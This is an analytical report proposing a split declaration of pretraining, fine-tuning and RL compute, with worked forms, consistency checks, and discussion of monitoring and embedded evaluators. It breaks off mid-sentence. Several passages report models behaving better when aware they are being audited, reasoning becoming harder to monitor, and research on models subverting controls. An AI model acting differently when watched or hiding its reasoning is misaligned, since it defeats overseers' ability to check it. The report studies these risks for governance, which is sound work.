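The rate for pretraining is even less certain. One of the two estimates behind it comes from board games, and Ord calls the result an educated guess. His rates would make 75% pretraining and 25% RL the best division of any budget, because a tenfold increase in pretraining helps three times as much as one in RL. RL's 25% share falls within the 20–28% range from the chess experiments. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence, and fixed rates can't reproduce the rise in RL's best share seen in those experiments.

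A probably has the better base model, so it is more likely to lead on tasks that reasoning training hardly improves, such as writing fiction. It may also do relatively well when a user can make many attempts and keep the best. B has had more RL training on the tasks its developer chose, and comparisons of models with the same base suggest that such training can greatly improve results in mathematics and programming. A reader testing B could reasonably start with those subjects.

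The figures don't justify a prediction that B is better overall, or that its lead in mathematics would be 17 points rather than 5 or 30. They also don't show how B would compare with another company's model that had the same amounts of pretraining and RL.

B's lead could shrink if a user let A write 32,000 tokens as well. The effect depends on the compute A used per task in training. If its N corresponds to 8,000 tokens and it has no compute extrapolation, the extra tokens would not raise its score. With a slope of 0.5, they would add about 9 points and cut B's lead to 8. Readers therefore need to know, for each model, the answer length used in the test and the length typical of the longest tasks in training.

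### When algorithms matter more than compute

All these calculations assume that a FLOP yields about the same improvement in both models. McCandlish's bound of 10^26 FLOP for most of 2026's Claude models is a strong reason to doubt that assumption when the models come from different companies or years.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish has since clarified on X that the bound includes post-training and RL. So the models below the bound did not get their ability from a huge RL run that Anthropic had left out.

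In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov says the strongest models, those in the Mythos and Fable series, may be exceptions that took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks the models below that bound are more likely to include the Opus 4.5 to 4.8 releases. These are guesses, since Anthropic has not published a figure for any of these models.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability and thinks total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's real ability than pretraining loss. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the compute threshold for regulating large developers should fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

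Researchers often express such progress as a multiplier on compute. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a developer can match last year's 3 × 10^26 FLOP model with 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that the methods that arrived in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. A reader who didn't know about this improvement and compared this year's declared compute with that of last year's models would underestimate the new model's effective compute by a factor of three.

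No single multiplier will correct for this, because many improvements help more at larger scales (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25, so a multiplier measured in small experiments would be far too low for a frontier model. The chess law has the same problem, because the best split at 10^20 FLOP might depend on methods that behave differently at 10^26.

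The objection is decisive against inferring capability directly from FLOP. Reporting the stages separately doesn't answer it, because even a detailed breakdown of compute doesn't show how efficient the developer's methods are.

But outsiders who want to measure algorithmic progress need the separate figures. They estimate it as the improvement left after accounting for compute, so any compute they miss will look like better algorithms. Suppose a developer trains two successive models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, and the second scores much higher. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the methods had improved. If the separate figures showed that RL compute grew from 8 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP while pretraining compute fell by a third, the fourfold increase in RL, or the longer answers that came with it, might explain part of the gain. If pretraining compute, RL compute and answer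 length had all stayed the same, the case for better methods or data would be much stronger.

These comparisons work best between models that one developer released a few months apart, because their methods are likely to be similar. After several releases, a reader could fit a rough trend for that developer and notice when a new model doesn't fit it.

Separate figures would also show a shift from pretraining to RL, which a total can hide. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller, cheaper base models with very intensive RL. A company that made this change could declare a lower total and still release a stronger model. With separate figures, a regulator would see pretraining fall and RL rise, and could ask for tests before relying on the lower total. Developers would have to declare compute for models below 10^26 FLOP, which already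 include many of 2026's Claude models.

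## The line items of a declaration

A regulator can notice that a developer has moved compute from pretraining to RL only if the developer counts both the same way each time. The form below is a proposed way to do that, and no regulator or company has adopted it. Its fields are based on evidence of where published compute figures are misleading or unclear.

The fields fall into three tiers. The separation tier contains the minimum a reader needs to distinguish RL compute from pretraining compute. The recalculation tier lets others recalculate the RL total. The extrapolation tier helps a reader estimate what the model can do, and what it might do with more training or longer answers. A developer could publish the separation fields and give the others to a regulator in confidence, because details such as the number of rollouts per problem may help competitors copy the developer's methods.

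### Templates that already exist

The closest official template is the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the transparency chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* dates the chapter to 10 July 2025. The form has fields for the amount of computation used in training and how the provider measured it. It also has fields for training time in calendar days and in chip-days for each type of chip, the amount of training data, any earlier model the provider started from, and the use of non-public synthetic data.

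The EU's Model Documentation Form has no line for RL. The provider gives one total for training compute, to two significant figures for the EU's AI Office and as an order of magnitude for national authorities. Both have to request it, and companies that build products on the model do not receive it. A provider could mention RL in the general description of training, for which the form recommends 400 words, but nothing requires a figure there. The EU could fix much of this by splitting the cell for total compute into three, for pretraining, fine-tuning and RL.

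Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a public database of more than 3,700 models, updated on 24 November 2026. Denain and Wu took most of their FLOP counts from it. They define a model's final-run compute as pretraining plus post-training compute. Where a developer had disclosed too little for a precise estimate, Denain and Wu gave a 90% confidence interval, which is good practice for declarations too.

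Reports on open models often already list compute on separate lines. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports, in only a few sentences, about 40 GPU-hours for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 for its final RL run of some 1,300 steps, and about 20,000 in total, including experiments. Morrison and colleagues recommend that all developers report each stage, and cite their own accounts for Olmo 3 as proof that this is practical.

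The company-wide logs that Dean and Larsen propose would supply some of the numbers. The logs include a column showing whether an inference job's output feeds into training, which would help a developer find its RL rollouts among other internal jobs. The published summaries of these logs would also include an error rate and the ratios used to convert between types of chip.

### Separating RL from pretraining

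| Field | Unit | Exact definition | Misreading if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Name, date | The exact version described, and the last day of training covered | A reader applies an old figure to a model that has since had more RL |
| Base model | Name, version, developer | The model at the end of pretraining, even if another company trained it | A reader omits the base model's pretraining or counts it twice |
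| Pretraining compute | FLOP | All training on existing text up to the base model, including midtraining and long documents, with inherited and added compute on separate lines | A cut in pretraining offsets a rise in RL, and the total seems unchanged |
| Fine-tuning compute | FLOP | Training on existing answers, or on existing pairs of better and worse answers | A reader takes fine-tuning for RL |
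| RL compute | FLOP | Generating, scoring and training on the model's own rollouts, added up over every run that contributed to the model | A reader assumes that RL was negligible, or the same as in a similar model |
| Teachers and synthetic data | Names, tokens, FLOP | Each model that wrote training text, the tokens learned from it, the compute for writing and selecting them, and the teacher's own pretraining and RL compute if known | A distilled model appears to have had hardly any reasoning training |
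| RL after release | FLOP | RL added since the model first came out under this name | Small updates add up without anyone noticing |
| Error range | Per cent, for each line | The range that the developer expects to contain the true figure | An acceptable error in the total is larger than the whole RL stage |

A name alone may not identify the base model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that began as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The paper gives the exact revision downloaded and lists each stage that followed, including further pretraining on English and Indian-language text. Nvidia did the original pretraining and the new developer did the further pretraining, so the form has a separate line for each.

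The pretraining line also has a practical advantage. A developer can complete it before RL begins, since nothing that happens later will change it.

The tier on separating two kinds of compute also covers teacher models, because a model with a low RL figure may have learned to reason from a teacher, as Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did. Without this information, readers would be most wrong about the models with the smallest RL figures.

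The error range has to apply to each line separately, because the 30% margin that the European Commission accepts on total compute can exceed the compute used in a model's entire RL stage.

A developer that knows its GPU-hours but has no token counts could still declare FLOP as a range, by converting the hours using a low and a high value for utilisation. That would be better than declaring hours alone, which readers can't safely compare across stages.

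### Recalculating the RL total

A developer fills in these fields once for each RL run.

| Field | Unit | Exact definition | Misreading if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Number | Parameters used for each token, and whether embeddings count | A reader uses the full size of a mixture-of-experts model and greatly overestimates RL |
| Attention | Layers, width | The number of layers with attention, and the attention width | A reader underestimates the compute for long rollouts |
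| Steps | Number | Rounds of generation and training, however many updates each contains | A reader takes four updates in one step for four steps |
| Prompts per step | Number | Problems sent for generation, before any filtering | A reader misses the compute for problems that the developer dropped |
| Rollouts per prompt | Number | Attempts started at each problem | A reader counts problems as if each had one attempt |
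| Rollout length | Tokens, mean and maximum | Prompt, model's text and tool output, averaged over the whole run | A reader assumes that every rollout reached the limit |
| Tokens generated | Tokens | Every token that the processors worked through to produce rollouts | A reader counts only the tokens used in updates |
| Tokens trained on | Tokens, passes | Tokens in the rollouts used for updates, and how often each was used | A reader assumes one update for every generated token |
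| Share discarded | Per cent of tokens generated | Tokens in rollouts that no update used | A wasteful run looks like a longer one |
| Extra passes | Tokens | Tokens processed again to recalculate old probabilities or to run a reference copy | A reader's total is up to a third too low |
| Grader | Name, active parameters, tokens, FLOP | Each model that scores rollouts, and all the tokens it reads or writes | A reader treats scoring as free |
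| GPU-hours and chip | Hours, chip type, precision | All processor time reserved for the run, including idle time and restarts | A reader converts hours to FLOP at the rate for pretraining |

Without these fields, outsiders have to estimate compute from indirect evidence. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the compute used in several published RL runs, some of whose developers had not reported GPU-hours. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model, the paper takes the number of processors, prompts and rollouts from the public training recipe and infers the number of steps from the training curves. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scales down the generation time of a 7-billion-parameter run. The developers could have made these estimates unnecessary by reporting the GPU-hours for each run.

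The entry for tokens trained on can be zero. Two of the methods that *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) compares never update the model, but they still use compute for prompts, answers and every call to a judge model.

Grading can use a substantial share of the hardware. *RLPE* (2026) uses RL to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for other models. Each run used five GPUs, of which two updated the model, one generated rollouts, and two ran a separate grading model. A 50-step run took 9 to 14 hours, or 45 to 70 GPU-hours, 40% of which were for grading.

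GPU-hours need an exact definition too. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, at 41% utilisation. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 GPU-hours, but Morrison and colleagues list 1,050,287 for pretraining. Average utilisation over all the listed hours was therefore closer to 30%, and applying 41% to them would overestimate the FLOP by about a third.

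A reader who trusts the declared RL total doesn't need any of these fields, so they don't belong in the separation tier. They also reveal more about how a developer trains its models. Researchers routinely publish such settings. Khatri and colleagues, for example, give 48 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt, and separate limits for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. A company with a commercial lead has more reason to keep them confidential, but it could still show them to a regulator or an auditor.

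### Extrapolating capability

| Field | Unit | Exact definition | Misreading if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task domains | Per cent of tokens generated | The share of RL for each broad subject, with a sentence on what earned a reward | A reader expects improvement in subjects that RL did not cover |
| Held-out pass rates | Per cent, at stated RL FLOP | The mean pass rate on problems kept out of training, before RL and at four or more later points, with the same length limit each time | A reader assumes that the next tenfold increase will help as much as the last |
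| Pretraining loss | Bits per byte | The base model's average prediction error on a named public text | A reader takes equal pretraining FLOP for equally good base models |
| Answer length in tests | Tokens, mean and limit | The length of the answers behind each published score | A reader credits extra RL with a gain that came from longer answers |
| Training length | Tokens | The rollout length within which 99% of RL compute fell | A reader wrongly assumes that answers longer than those in training will keep improving |

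A list of the subjects used in RL may not be enough for a reader to understand what the model learned. Raj and colleagues trained their model on four kinds of checkable task, and it improved at mathematics, science and following instructions. But the rewards did not require answers in the language requested. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Readers could not have predicted this from a list of subjects, though they might have from a sentence about the rewards.

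The form calls for at least four pass rates after RL starts because the S-shaped curve has three constants to fit once the starting rate is known. Three later points would determine the curve exactly and leave no data to test it against. The points should also be spread out. Khatri and colleagues usually excluded results from the first 1,500 GPU-hours because this made their fits more stable. Measuring after each doubling of RL compute would work well for most runs.

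Bits per byte makes loss comparable between developers that use different tokenizers, because it divides the total prediction error by the length of the original text. Ettinger and colleagues already use this unit to compare small models during development. Every developer still has to use the same text, and a public text may have been in the training data, so a regulator might do better to supply a private one.

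There is a good case for moving answer length to the separation tier, since it can affect a score more than a large difference in RL. However, it describes a test rather than the training, and a developer that publishes no scores has nothing to enter. A developer that does publish a score should print the answer length beside it, even if it completes no other field in this tier. The *Model Documentation Form* asks for the compute needed to perform a stated task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. From that figure, a reader can work out the compute per token but not how many tokens the model writes to answer a question.

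Pass rates and domain shares are probably the most commercially sensitive entries on the form, because they show how well a developer's RL works and where the developer has concentrated its effort. They are also the least useful entries for working out how much of a model's compute went to RL, which is another reason to leave them until last.

### A completed form for an invented model

Suppose a developer has trained a reasoning model called Example-2, using an earlier model of its own, Example-1, as the teacher.

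| Tier | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Version and date | Example-2, first release, 1 December 2026 |
| | Base model | Example-2 Base, same developer |
| | Pretraining compute | 3.05 × 10^25 FLOP, on 5.0 × 10^13 tokens |
| | Fine-tuning compute | 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, on 5.0 × 10^10 tokens used twice |
| | RL compute | 3.63 × 10^24 FLOP, in one run |
| | Teachers and synthetic data | Example-1 (150 billion active parameters) wrote 2.0 × 10^11 tokens, using 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP; Example-2 learned from a quarter of them. Example-1 had 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 5.0 × 10^23 of RL |
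| | RL after release | None so far |
| | Error range | Pretraining ±3%; fine-tuning and synthetic data ±10%; RL −2% to +15% |
| Recalculation | Active parameters | 1.0 × 10^11, excluding the embedding lookup table |
| | Attention | 50 layers, width 8,192 |
| | Steps | 10,000 |
| | Prompts per step | 1,000 |
| | Rollouts per prompt | 16 |
| | Rollout length | Mean 25,000 tokens, maximum 65,536 |
| | Tokens generated | 4.0 × 10^12 |
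| | Tokens trained on | 3.0 × 10^12, one pass |
| | Share discarded | 25% |
| | Extra passes | 3.0 × 10^12 tokens, to recalculate old probabilities |
| | Grader | Example-Judge, 5.0 × 10^10 active parameters, 1.0 × 10^12 tokens, 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| | GPU-hours and chip | 10.2 million on H100s, 16-bit |
| Extrapolation | Task domains | Mathematics 40% and programming 40%, rewarded for correct answers and passed tests; writing and general questions 20%, scored by the grader |
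| | Held-out pass rates | 30% before RL; 41% at 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP; 50% at 9.1 × 10^23; 57% at 1.8 × 10^24; 62% at the end |
| | Pretraining loss | 0.60 bits per byte on a named text |
| | Answer length in tests | Mathematics test: 84% at a mean of 30,000 tokens, 67% at 8,000; limit 65,536 |
| | Training length | 60,000 tokens |

The RL settings give 10,000 × 1,000 × 16 = 160 million rollouts. At a mean of 25,000 tokens each, that makes 4.0 × 10^12 tokens, as declared. The RL total follows from the other entries:

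generation: 2 × 10^11 × (4.0 × 10^12) = 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP

old probabilities: 2 × 10^11 × (3.0 × 10^12) = 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP

updates: 6 × 10^11 × (3.0 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

attention, at about 10% of the three lines above: 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

grader: 10^11 × (1.0 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

These add up to 3.63 × 10^24. The error range is lopsided because the developer calculated attention compute from the mean rollout length, which can only underestimate it. In the most extreme case, where every rollout was either very short or at the limit, the total would be about 15% higher.

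RL compute is 12% of pretraining compute in FLOP. In GPU-hours it would be about 42%, if pretraining took 24.5 million hours at 35% utilisation and RL ran on the same chips at 10%. On the *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office would see a total of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and a national authority would see 10^25. Without RL, the AI Office would see 3.1 × 10^25 and the national authority would still see 10^25, so the national authority could not tell from that figure that RL had taken place.

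The pass rates follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 70%. Extrapolating that curve gives about 66% after twice as much RL, while assuming the same gain as in the last doubling gives 67%. The two predictions would differ much more after a hundredfold increase, because the S-shaped curve could add at most 8 points.

### The same form for Olmo 3

Few developers have published as much as the Allen Institute for AI. The next table shows the completed form for its Olmo 3 Think 32B model. The entries come from the cost section of Ettinger and colleagues' technical report, later cost measurements by Morrison and colleagues, and the general description of the model. "Blank" means that these sources do not supply the entry. Readers can fill some of the blanks from the training code, logs and checkpoints that the institute released.

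| Tier | Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Version and date | Olmo 3 Think 32B, later extended as version 3.1 | Published |
| | Base model | Olmo 3 Base 32B, same developer | Published |
| | Pretraining compute | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, on 5.8 × 10^12 tokens | Calculated from published token counts |
| | Fine-tuning compute | About 8 × 10^21 FLOP, plus 661 GPU-hours of preference training | FLOP calculated, assuming two runs of 22 billion tokens |
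| | RL compute | At least 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP | Calculated from tokens trained on |
| | Teachers and synthetic data | 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD MI250X chips, for the whole Olmo 3 family | Hours published; FLOP and this model's share blank |
| | RL after release | 21 days on 224 processors, for version 3.1 | Published; FLOP blank |
| | Error range | | Blank |
| Recalculation | Active parameters | 32 billion | Published |
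| | Attention | Full attention in one layer out of four, a 4,096-token window in the rest | Published in part |
| | Steps, prompts per step, rollouts per prompt | | Blank; available from the released code and logs |
| | Rollout length | Mean over 10,000 tokens, maximum 32,768 | Published |
| | Tokens generated | | Blank |
| | Tokens trained on | 18.7 billion | Published |
| | Share discarded, extra passes | | Blank |
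| | Grader | | Blank |
| | GPU-hours and chip | 95,900 on H100s, of which 68,500 for generation | Published |
| Extrapolation | Task domains | Mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat | Published; shares blank |
| | Held-out pass rates | Gains from RL of 8–13 points on instruction following and 5–6 on reasoning | End points only, from public benchmarks |
| | Pretraining loss | | Blank on a common text |
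| | Answer length in tests | 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, for version 3.1 | Score published; length blank |
| | Training length | | Blank |

The missing count of generated tokens matters little for the comparison with pretraining. If the institute trained once on everything it generated, generation took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and the updates took 3.6 × 10^21, for a total of 4.8 × 10^21. If it discarded half of what it generated, the total would be 6.0 × 10^21. Either way, RL used about 0.5% as many FLOP as pretraining, but almost 9% as many GPU-hours. Fine-tuning used more FLOP than either estimate for RL, but less than a fifth as many GPU-hours.

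A blank grader entry is harder to work around. The institute's RL included general chat, which a program usually can't score, so a second model probably graded some of the rollouts. Without the grader's size and token count, a reader can't put an upper limit on the RL total.

The synthetic-data entry is 4.9 million hours, more than three times the GPU-hours of all the final runs in the family. Morrison and colleagues keep the two figures separate because an hour on the AMD chips is not equivalent to one on an H100. Some of the synthetic-data compute went to removing RL problems that the model already solved too often, so part of the compute behind the RL results lies outside the RL run.

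The version field would resolve a more serious doubt about which version of the model the reported RL hours cover. Ettinger and colleagues say that the final RL runs for the original model took about five days, and that version 3.1 had another 21 days on 224 processors. That extension alone comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 that Morrison and colleagues give for the whole RL stage. But the institute would have needed about 800 processors to use 95,900 GPU-hours in five days. The reported total doesn't fit either version neatly, so a reader could be wrong by a factor of two or more about how much RL a particular version had.

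Outsiders could fill in many of the extrapolation fields by running Olmo's released checkpoints on a common set of problems and recording the length of the answers. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the pass rates from partway through training.

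## Checking a declaration and recognising errors

Several fields on the form describe the same RL run in different ways, so the recipient can check most of them with simple arithmetic. Suppose a regulator receives these entries, one of which is wrong, for a reasoning model called Example-3 that had a single RL run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| RL compute | 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, −2% to +10% |
| Active parameters | 8.0 × 10^10 |
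| Attention | 40 layers, width 8,192 |
| Steps | 12,000 |
| Prompts per step | 500 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 |
| Rollout length | Mean 20,000 tokens, maximum 65,536 |
| Tokens generated | 1.92 × 10^12 |
| Tokens trained on | 1.44 × 10^12, one pass |
| Share discarded | 25% |
| Extra passes | None |
| Grader | None; programs check all answers |
| GPU-hours and chip | 3.0 million on H100s, 16-bit |
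| Held-out pass rates | 25% before RL; 38% at 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP; 45% at 1.9 × 10^23; 52% at 3.8 × 10^23; 57% at the end |
| Answer length in tests | Mean 24,000 tokens on a mathematics test |

### Running the checks

The token count comes first because the FLOP depend on it. Steps, prompts, rollouts and mean length multiply to

12,000 × 500 × 16 × 20,000 = 1.92 × 10^12 tokens

This matches the entry, and training on 1.44 × 10^12 of those tokens does leave 25% discarded. These fields are counts, so they should normally agree to within rounding, except when prompts are long. If 5,000 of the 20,000 tokens were a prompt that the software processed once for all sixteen rollouts, the developer would correctly report 23% fewer tokens generated than the multiplication gives.

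The next step is to calculate the FLOP from the tokens and parameters:

generation: 2 × (8.0 × 10^10) × (1.92 × 10^12) ≈ 3.07 × 10^23

updates: 6 × (8.0 × 10^10) × (1.44 × 10^12) ≈ 6.91 × 10^23

attention, at about 8% of both: 0.82 × 10^23

The total is 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, 44% more than the developer declared and far outside its error range. The developer left out the compute for generating rollouts. The difference is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which equals the compute for generation, including attention. Dividing the declared figure by active parameters and by tokens trained on gives 6.5, or 6.0 without attention, and an update alone takes six operations per parameter per token. The regulator can confirm the omission by asking the developer one question.

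The remaining checks would have missed the mistake. To find the implied utilisation, the regulator divides the declared FLOP by what the processors could have done at their peak rate:

(7.5 × 10^23) ÷ (3.0 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15) ≈ 6.9%

With the corrected total, utilisation is 10%, and both values are ordinary for RL. A result above 20% or below 1% warrants a check, and one above 100% is impossible. The lower limit has to be this low because Olmo 3's published hours and tokens imply only about 1.4%, excluding attention and any grader. Very low utilisation suggests that the hours cover more work than the FLOP do, and very high utilisation suggests the opposite.

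The regulator can check the pass rates by fitting the S-shaped curve to the starting rate and the next three points, then predicting the last one. Here the fit has a ceiling of 65% and predicts about 57%, as declared. Leaving out generation lowered every compute figure by roughly the same proportion, which shifts the whole curve along the logarithmic axis without changing its shape. A final rate of 63% would have been suspicious, because repeated runs of one recipe differ by only about two percentage points. It could have meant that the developer had raised the length limit partway through, switched to easier problems, or added the results of another run.

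For the last check, the regulator gives the released model 100 problems from the same mathematics test and counts the tokens. This is usually possible even when a developer hides the reasoning, because customers pay for those tokens and the bill lists them. Answer lengths vary widely. If their standard deviation is as large as their mean, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of 10%, so a result of 27,000 tokens would be consistent with the declared 24,000. A result of 60,000 would be inconsistent, but the reason could be that the regulator used a different effort setting or that the developer has trained the model further since the declaration.

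### Common honest errors

| Error | Effect on the declared figure | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the updates | Misses a quarter of the FLOP if the model trains once on everything it generates, and more if it discards rollouts | RL FLOP ÷ active parameters ÷ tokens trained on is close to six |
| Converting RL hours at the pretraining rate | Triples RL FLOP if true utilisation is 10% and pretraining ran at 30% | Both stages have the same FLOP per GPU-hour |
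| Confusing hours with seconds | Wrong by a factor of 3,600 | Implied utilisation above 100% or far below 1% |
| Using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | About 18 times too high for DeepSeek-V3 | Implied utilisation above 100% |
| Using the maximum rollout length as the mean | Often several times too high | Tokens generated equal rollouts × the length limit |
| Leaving out a teacher | RL line correct, but misleadingly small | Strong reasoning and long answers before RL begins |
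| Reporting only the last RL run | Misses every earlier run | The pass rate "before RL" is well above the base model's |

Counting only the updates is an easy mistake to make, since some researchers do it deliberately in their papers. The undercount is largest for agents. In Gill and colleagues' customer-service run, it would have left out 89% of the compute.

Two of the errors in the table can occur even when all the arithmetic is correct. A developer that leaves out its teacher model can still report consistent figures for its own RL run, so to detect the omission the reader has to compare the size of the run with the model's abilities. If RL used a tiny fraction of 1% of pretraining compute and the model still reasons at length, as with Phi-4-reasoning, the reader should ask where the fine-tuning data came from.

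Developers may report only the last RL run when different teams handle different stages. For DeepSeek-R1, reporting only the last RL stage would have omitted the training that did most to make it a reasoning model. A list of task domains can help reveal this error. If the declared RL consists entirely of software tasks but the model excels at competition mathematics, there was probably an earlier run or a teacher model. Unusually low utilisation may be another sign, because it results from recording GPU-hours for the whole project but FLOP for only one run.

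### What outside observation can add

All of these checks except the one on answer length compare the developer's figures with one another. A developer that halved its reported steps, tokens, FLOP and GPU-hours together would pass every check, and only evidence from outside the form could reveal the understatement.

According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud providers' billing records are the most practical source of independent evidence. They already contain chip types and chip-hours, so they could confirm the GPU-hours entry for a developer that rents its processors. They don't cover a developer's own data centres, and one provider's records won't show work placed with another.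 Chips could also count their own operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that a version suitable for regulation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Even a perfect counter would produce a single total, with the same drawbacks as a single declared total. To check the declared RL figure, an observer would have to distinguish RL from pretraining and from serving customers. Distinguishing RL from serving is difficult because in both cases the model processes a prompt and generates an answer one token at a time, and only the weight updates in RL look like training.

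Ansari describes classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, when the operator cooperates. But in Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, 80% of the processors generated rollouts, and generation took 71% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's RL stage. Even a perfect classifier would therefore label most of each run as inference, and an observer who counted only the part labelled as training would make the same mistake as Example-3's developer.

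This matters for rules that treat inference as harmless. One proposal from AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving less for developing new models. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, to stop them from having customers generate their rollouts. Auditors inside the companies would check that "external inference" really is external.

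An observer might still find signs of RL in the network traffic. A model with 100 billion parameters occupies 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an RL run that updates every parameter must repeatedly send new copies to the processors that generate rollouts. A model serving customers changes far less often. Rollouts also come in groups with identical prompts, whereas customers' prompts vary and are more frequent at some times of day. It is uncertain how well a classifier could use these differences, and a developer trying to hide a run could disguise some of them. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion.

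Monitoring designed for inference has a different gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion study, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. But it covers models that commercial providers serve to users, and developers usually generate rollouts internally, before a model has any users. It also finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself.

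### Why a developer might shift compute to RL

Once a figure on the form determines what a developer may do, the developer has a reason to move compute to another line. Kaplan warns that under a limit on pretraining alone, companies could turn to smaller base models and heavier RL. 机器之心 reports that he thinks they might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage.

The form allows a simple check for the second tactic. In one pass, an RL run can't train on many more tokens than it generated. If a run generated 2 × 10^12 tokens and trained on 10^13 in one pass, about 8 × 10^12 came from somewhere else, and training on those tokens should be reported on the pretraining or fine-tuning line.

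A developer could also deliberately raise its declared pretraining loss. Kaplan lists several ways to do this, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these has to weaken the model after RL, and customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite loss on normal text. Lowering a capability score does the developer more harm, because it has to sell a worse product or lie about the results. A regulator should therefore be more wary of a surprisingly high loss than of a surprisingly low test score, at least while a limit on loss is in force.

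A real shift of compute from pretraining to RL is not an error, and a correct declaration would show it. Kaplan is concerned that the resulting models may be less safe. His evidence comes from four Claude models that entered post-training as a group. Anthropic scored them for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He also says that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and that intensive training can amplify a flaw in the rewards of even one. He links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

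Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. The comparison also varies the strength of the base model, not the amount of RL on a given base, so it supports the claim that heavier RL makes models worse less directly than the claim that better base models are easier to align. Testing the claim about RL would take several versions of one model with different amounts of RL.

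OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has measured this effect and that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat less legible. He adds that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. But he replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, and he still considers limiting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted the greater risk. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki's forecast that current auditing methods will degrade further as loss falls and that models will become more aware of being tested. If he is right, audit scores are least reliable for the models with the best scores.

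Two days before Kaplan's article appeared, Larsen and colleagues considered the objection that a limit on loss ignores post-training. They agreed that such a limit is incomplete but thought it would still slow progress, and that companies could add limits on post-training later. The disagreement is about which limits to adopt first. Either approach requires a way to see how much RL a developer has done.

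### Independent evaluators inside the companies

Outside specialists may soon be in a position to check a declaration. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. The arrangements that companies have since announced are narrower than those the company heads called for.

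Anthropic has gone furthest towards giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The company gives compute and training information, the kind in the form's confidential fields, as examples of what it can show to evaluators but considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

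OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. One agreement is with Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under scoped access rules. They will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and they have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Their four stated areas do not include checking compute figures.

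Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by developers about safety. Checking a compute declaration would fit this method, because every entry is a specific claim, and most are easier to check than a claim that a model is safe. Apollo's argument against testing only finished models also applies, since nobody can count discarded rollouts by questioning the released model.

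With access to the logs and saved checkpoints, an evaluator could confirm the entries that outsiders have to take on trust:

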